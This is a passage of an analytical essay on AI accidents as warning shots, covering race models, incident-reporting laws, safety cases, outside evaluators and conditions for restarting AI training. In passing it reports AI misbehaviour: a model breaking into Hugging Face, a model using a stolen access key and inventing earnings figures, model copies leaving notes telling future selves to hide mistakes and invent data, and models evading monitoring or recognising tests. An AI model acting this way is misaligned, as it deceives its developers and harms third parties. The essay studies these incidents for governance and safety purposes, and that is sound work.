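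Some critics are willing to believe Amodei is sincere but think he asks for far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, calls the second essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

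Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, doesn't want to lose its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to succeed, or how it would find out in time that it could not.

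### Testing the prediction that a scare won't end the race

Tan's race model predicts that a warning shot alone will not stop rivals. The months after July fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI resumed training twice, and its competitors kept releasing models. Trump's view of the race is close to Tan's assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. Amodei was alarmed enough to ask for a slowdown, but he still rejects a full stop, partly because someone else might finish first.

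Other parts of the record fit Tan's model less well. Anthropic delayed a model with no guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. The median lead in Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could erase most of a typical lead. The rivals in Tan's model would never give that up voluntarily. But Tan's model is about the final decision to deploy an AI that ends the race, and Anthropic may not believe its next model is that important.

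The break-in is also a rough test of a more detailed prediction. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival speeds up after the rival has an accident, but both slow down if the accident discredits a method they share. Amodei treated the break-in as a warning about the whole industry, and Anthropic later became more cautious too, which looks like the second case. However, Anthropic had discovered incidents of its own by then, so it had less reason than usual to think it was the safer developer.

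Other race models could explain the same events. OpenAI stopped its agents and kept competing, much like the firms in Choi and colleagues' model. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down only for a while. A few short pauses aren't enough evidence to tell which of these models is right.

There is also no way to know what would have happened without the break-in. OpenAI might have paused because of Astra's hacking ability, and Amodei might have asked for a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development. The break-in may even have delayed the industry a good deal while other causes sped it up by more. Economists could compare countries that Chernobyl affected differently, but every leading AI company learned about the Hugging Face break-in at about the same time, and most of them use similar methods.

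Less than five months is too short to judge lasting effects. Much of the official response consists of meetings and reports still to come. Three Mile Island led to new rules for years, and the first deadline in the White House accord is still weeks away. The response could also weaken if, for example, OpenAI decides that monitoring costs too much or evaluators lose access once the public stops paying attention.

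The harm was also small. People who hope a warning shot will stop the AI race usually have in mind something much worse than a break-in that hurt nobody. The events of 2026 therefore don't rule out that a deadly accident would lead to a ban, but they give no reason to want such an accident.

A country that slows down would not necessarily lose the race, either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train their models partly on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes obtain secrets. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

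Suppose Chinese companies save six months of work by following American ones. If the Americans held back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Tan's model doesn't include this effect. Limits on American computing power would probably shrink the lead, but the ChinaTalk article doesn't expect them to eliminate it. If the article is right, American companies have more room to slow down than many of their executives claim.

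Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative than its announcement in November. If the company isn't satisfied with its security and a rival is about to overtake it, it will have to choose between delaying longer and staying ahead. A longer delay would be evidence against a strict version of Tan's prediction. Outsiders could learn little from an on-time start, since Anthropic might have finished the security work.

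## Consequences for governance and research

Governments and developers can work on making the first attempt at advanced AI safer, or on preparing for what happens if it fails. The right balance depends on how likely a second attempt is. The following numbers are only an illustration:

- The first attempt has a 30% chance of failing.
- If it fails, there is a 60% chance that people survive with the means to try again.
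- If they do, there is a 90% chance that somebody tries again.
- The retry has a 70% chance of success.

The first attempt succeeds in 70% of cases. A second attempt happens in about 16% of cases (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9) and succeeds in about 11% of all cases, which brings the chance of eventual success to 81%. If only one failure in ten were survivable, a second attempt would happen in fewer than 3% of cases, and the chance of eventual success would be 72%.

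| Improvement | Points added if 60% of failures are survivable | Points added if 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| Retry succeeds 80% of the time instead of 70% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| First attempt fails 27.4% of the time instead of 30% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Somebody always tries again | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Ten more failures in every hundred are survivable | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If most failures are survivable, a ten-point improvement in the retry is worth about as much as a 2.6-point cut in the first attempt's risk. If few are survivable, that 2.6-point cut is worth nine times as much as the ten-point improvement. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be a takeover, as Yudkowsky does, should therefore put nearly all their effort into the first attempt, while someone who expects a contained accident has more reason to plan for the second.

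A retry is also dangerous. If a second failure is as likely to be unsurvivable as the first, allowing retries raises the chance of eventual success from 70% to 81%, but also the chance of an unsurvivable failure from 12% to 14%. People willing to go without advanced AI might prefer that nobody try again.

### Acting early or waiting for political will

The main reason to act early is that rules that arrive only after a failure can't help in the 12% of cases in which the first failure is unsurvivable. The usual objection is that governments rarely restrict a profitable industry over a danger that voters haven't seen, so people who push for strict laws too soon may waste their effort. Early rules may also aim at the wrong danger. Before the accidents of 2026, Amodei himself said that much stronger action should depend on better evidence of concrete danger.

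Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements of his proposal: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent auditors with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI models' self-improvement, and slower frontier development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The government could also block models that failed independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers this too weak and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

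Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. But Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders support a bill to address the public's worries about AI. So political will can grow without a disaster, though President Trump could veto the bill. Even if he does, Congress could quickly pass the already written bill after an accident.

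### Preparing for an event that nobody can interpret

The American reaction to Sputnik shows that a shock can greatly increase support for an existing proposal. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a national science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million. Congress eventually created one but gave it only $3.5 million for its first full year. The foundation's budget then roughly tripled within two years of Sputnik's launch. However, the money went toward speeding up the race, so people who want restraint after an AI accident need to have a plan for it ready.

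Ambiguous events are the hardest to plan for. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and investigators have not confirmed whether AI played any part. Officials who wait for certainty in such a case may lose the chance to contain the attack, but they will soon lose public support if they assume the worst every time.

A plan can specify how much evidence each response requires. Suppose a two-week pause at one company would cost $200 million, and would prevent $2 billion of damage if that company's agents were responsible for an attack. Officials should then order the pause if there is more than a 10% chance that the agents were responsible, even if they probably were not. An order to preserve records costs far less, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

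Before an accident happens, each company could also commit to a published list of events that would make it stop training, whichever company was responsible. A fair list is easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have to stop first.

Somebody also needs the legal authority to order a pause. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders approve its safeguards. Some commentators expect the request to fail on free speech grounds. Whatever the outcome, a judge would have to decide during an emergency which work should stop and what counts as an adequate safeguard. A law passed in advance could settle much of this.

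Officials with the power to halt AI development could use it against companies they dislike. In 2026 the US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law could reduce this danger by listing the events that justify a pause, ending each pause after 30 days unless a court extends it, and requiring the government to publish its reasons. These limits would also let a company's lawyers delay a justified pause, so the first few days of a pause should probably not need a judge's approval.

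### Reporting and investigating incidents

Plans made in advance can't help if nobody hears about the incident. Three governments have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has a voluntary policy.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
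| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's own policy | In use since September 2026 | Six business days for simple cases, 12 for those that need a closer look |

The laws require reports to officials, while OpenAI's policy is about telling the public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the policy along with six further cases of misbehaviour by its models. In one, a model found somebody else's access key online, used it without permission and then invented earnings figures. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, a researcher at OpenAI said the company had acted voluntarily because the industry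 has no disclosure standard.

The legal definitions may exclude the kind of accident that would make a good early warning. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would not qualify on that basis. It might fall under another category, for models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the behaviour also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An unreleased model carried out the break-in, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and European laws, applies its risk procedures to released models but only in some cases to those the company uses internally.

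Public accounts of the accidents can also conflict on basic facts. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident behind OpenAI's September pause to 2 September. Other reports give 20 September, which is about when the pause began. Depending on which date is right, OpenAI either stopped almost immediately or took more than two weeks. A standard incident report would give the date.

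Companies have good reason to dislike reporting, because other people can use the reports against them. Florida's lawyers relied heavily on OpenAI's own admissions. If disclosure exposes companies to lawsuits they could avoid by staying silent, they will disclose as little as the law allows.

American aviation rules partly reduce the legal risk of disclosing mistakes. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Accident victims can still sue for damages, but courts can't admit the national accident board's conclusions as evidence. An AI law could similarly protect prompt and honest reports while keeping the penalties for concealment.

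The lessons also have to reach other developers. Soviet officials knew about the 1975 accident near Leningrad, but the operators at Chernobyl did not. California's AI incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, which could circulate technical details faster if competition law allows.

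Investigators need independence as well as information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. These terms are better than nothing, but they depend on OpenAI's agreement, whereas an air crash investigator can demand records without the airline's consent.

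### Conditions for restarting

After a pause, somebody has to decide when the next attempt is safe enough to begin. One approach is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too, during both development and deployment.

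On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers may struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The procedure works roughly as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from a Chinese financial news site:

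1. The team explains how it will train the model to behave, keep it contained and monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a newly discovered flaw undermines the safety case, the company must have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on it.

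The dissent report addresses a known weakness of safety cases, which is that the people preparing them may assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its operators had commissioned a safety case only a few years before. An official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Someone assigned to find flaws in the argument might have noticed the danger.

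Several vetoes also help only if the people who hold them think differently. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 88%, but it stays at 50% if they all share the same blind spot. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when safeguards stop it.

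The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. But by 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before it could go to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

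A critic could reply that OpenAI still decides whether it may restart. Its reviewers work for a company that loses money while it waits. Altman and Brockman later proposed that every developer prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a defined level of ability, but they left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal relies partly on perplexity scores from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check.

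A fixed waiting period is much easier to check than a safety case, but it may end before anybody has found the fault, as BOAC's break in Comet flights did in 1954. A safety case guards against this only if its reviewers are competent and independent. A sensible rule would require a minimum wait that outsiders can verify, then a review by people who don't work for the developer. Restricted trials could then come before a general release, and liability or prize-sharing would reduce the incentive to rush.

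### Rules that fix the wrong thing

A government under pressure may adopt a remedy before it understands the problem. After the Titanic sank in 1912 without enough lifeboats for everybody aboard, American reformers pressed for a law requiring ships to carry more. In July 1915 the owners of the Eastland, a Great Lakes passenger ship that was already unstable, added lifeboats and rafts to its upper decks. The extra weight probably helped cause the ship to roll over beside a Chicago dock three weeks later, killing 844 people.

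Lawmakers could make a similar mistake with AI. If Congress had reacted to the Hugging Face break-in by requiring stronger sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run untested models, it would have fixed the most obvious fault. But OpenAI concluded from the break-in that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, and added monitoring to most of its uses of frontier models. A company that met the legal standard for sandboxes might have seen no need for monitoring.

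Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as keeping agents out of other people's systems, and leaving the method to technical standards that are easier to update. They can also give a law an expiry date, but that date may arrive when the public has stopped paying attention. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. A compulsory review would avoid that problem if the rule stayed in force until it was replaced. This would also make a bad rule harder to remove, so the review should come early, perhaps within two years.

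### Letting small failures happen

If accidents teach lessons and create political will, tolerating a few small ones can seem sensible. The best argument for this is an analogy with forestry. When American authorities put out every small fire, dead wood built up and later fires were worse. Similarly, developers who prevent every visible accident might leave deeper faults in place until a more capable AI exposes them.

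Foresters now burn some of the wood deliberately. In May 2000, one such fire escaped in New Mexico and destroyed more than 200 homes in Los Alamos. Anyone who allows a small AI accident takes a similar risk, but without a forester's experience of how far it might spread. Suppose the lessons from a small accident would raise the retry's chance of success from 70% to 80% in the example at the start of this section. A 2% chance that the accident became unsurvivable would cancel the benefit.

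There are other strategic objections to allowing an accident. The public might come to see AI accidents as normal. A developer could excuse carelessness as research, and its rivals might speed up in response. If people discovered that safety advocates had let an accident happen, they would have good reason to distrust the advocates' next warning.

The moral objection applies even if the accident stays small. The people it harms haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and most of the benefit goes to others. Medical researchers can't infect patients without consent, however useful the results would be. Jesse Gelsinger did volunteer, but the consent form left out facts he needed.

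Training AI always carries some risk. thezvi thinks some expected damage is acceptable if a company can pay for it and does, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. Sean Heelan, a security researcher he quotes, sets a stricter standard. He thinks a company should train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem.

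Developers can learn many of the lessons of an accident without harming anyone, for instance by having their own models try to escape, as OpenAI does. A real accident may still reveal something these tests missed, which is a reason to investigate every accident thoroughly but does not justify deliberately allowing one.

### Keeping several approaches alive

If an accident discredits the usual way of building AI, the next developers will need a different method. Suppose a retry with the old method would have a 50% chance of success, and a retry with a very different method 80%. If the other numbers stay the same as in the opening example, having the second method ready would add almost five percentage points to the chance of eventual success.

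To preserve an unfashionable approach to AI, a small research group has to keep enough skilled people, working software and recent results for others to expand the work quickly. It can't match a leading company's models, but it doesn't need to. Neural network research survived its worst years partly in psychology departments, but its supporters were lucky to find a place there. Public funders could steadily support a few unfashionable approaches for ten years or more, so that these don't disappear each time language models improve.

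Funding alternative designs would probably cost little compared with what companies spend on data centres. A more serious objection is that each new way to build advanced AI adds another way for it to go wrong. A government that funds an alternative as insurance might start another race. It could lower that risk by funding small-scale work on how well each design can be understood and controlled, and by withholding money for large models until there is evidence that the design is safer. But small-scale results may be misleading, since some faults appear only in large models.

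Variety is also useful in safety research. Apollo will look for signs that OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, while Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models. One method may catch a fault that the other misses, whereas assessors who all used the same tests could all miss the same fault.

### Finding causes

OpenAI's guidelines partly address Yudkowsky and Soares' complaint that developers never find the cause of bad behaviour. They recommend two kinds of experiment for finding it. In an ablation, researchers repeat part of the training without a suspected ingredient, such as a faulty practice task, and see whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they return a model to the same situation many times and count how often it misbehaves. Neither experiment is reliable if the records have changed, so the guidelines also call for tamper-proof storage.

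Detecting rare behaviour requires a lot of testing. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes telling their future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found this in about 2% of the model's internal summaries. At that rate, researchers would need to read 149 independent summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding none in a much smaller sample after a repair would be little evidence that the repair had worked. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases, researchers would need to read about 30,000 summaries.

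Even 30,000 passed tests would prove little if the model could recognise when it was being tested, so finding the cause of a failure is more useful than counting passed tests. If researchers find the part of the training that led a model to hide its mistakes, they can remove it and look for the same problem elsewhere.

Even a thorough investigation may not find the cause, as happened with Vanguard, and developers will not accept an indefinite pause. They could instead restart with a less capable model or narrower permissions, and list the unknown cause as an open risk in the safety case. Reviewers should be less willing to accept such a restart the more harm a repeat failure could do.

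### Records for later developers

The people who make the next attempt may not have worked on the first one. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors have little reason to keep training logs, records of failed experiments or the safety team's notes. Governments could require developers to deposit these with a public archive, much as publishers send copies of books to national libraries. Somebody would have to pay for the archive and check that the files remain readable.

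The same records could help a reckless developer catch up. An archive could publish accident reports and descriptions of failed safety methods, but limit access to anything that explains how to make a model more capable. The two are hard to separate in some cases, because a full account of how a model escaped would also show how to escape. Such accounts could stay sealed until other developers had fixed the weakness that allowed the escape.

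Survivors of a collapse would need records that last without electricity or regular copying. In 2020 GitHub, the largest host of software code, stored a copy of its active public projects in a disused Arctic coal mine, on film that should last for centuries. The copy includes plenty of code for building neural networks but not companies' private accident reports, and the worst accidents would have happened after the copy was made. As things stand, the survivors' distant descendants might find instructions for repeating the first attempt but no account of why it failed.
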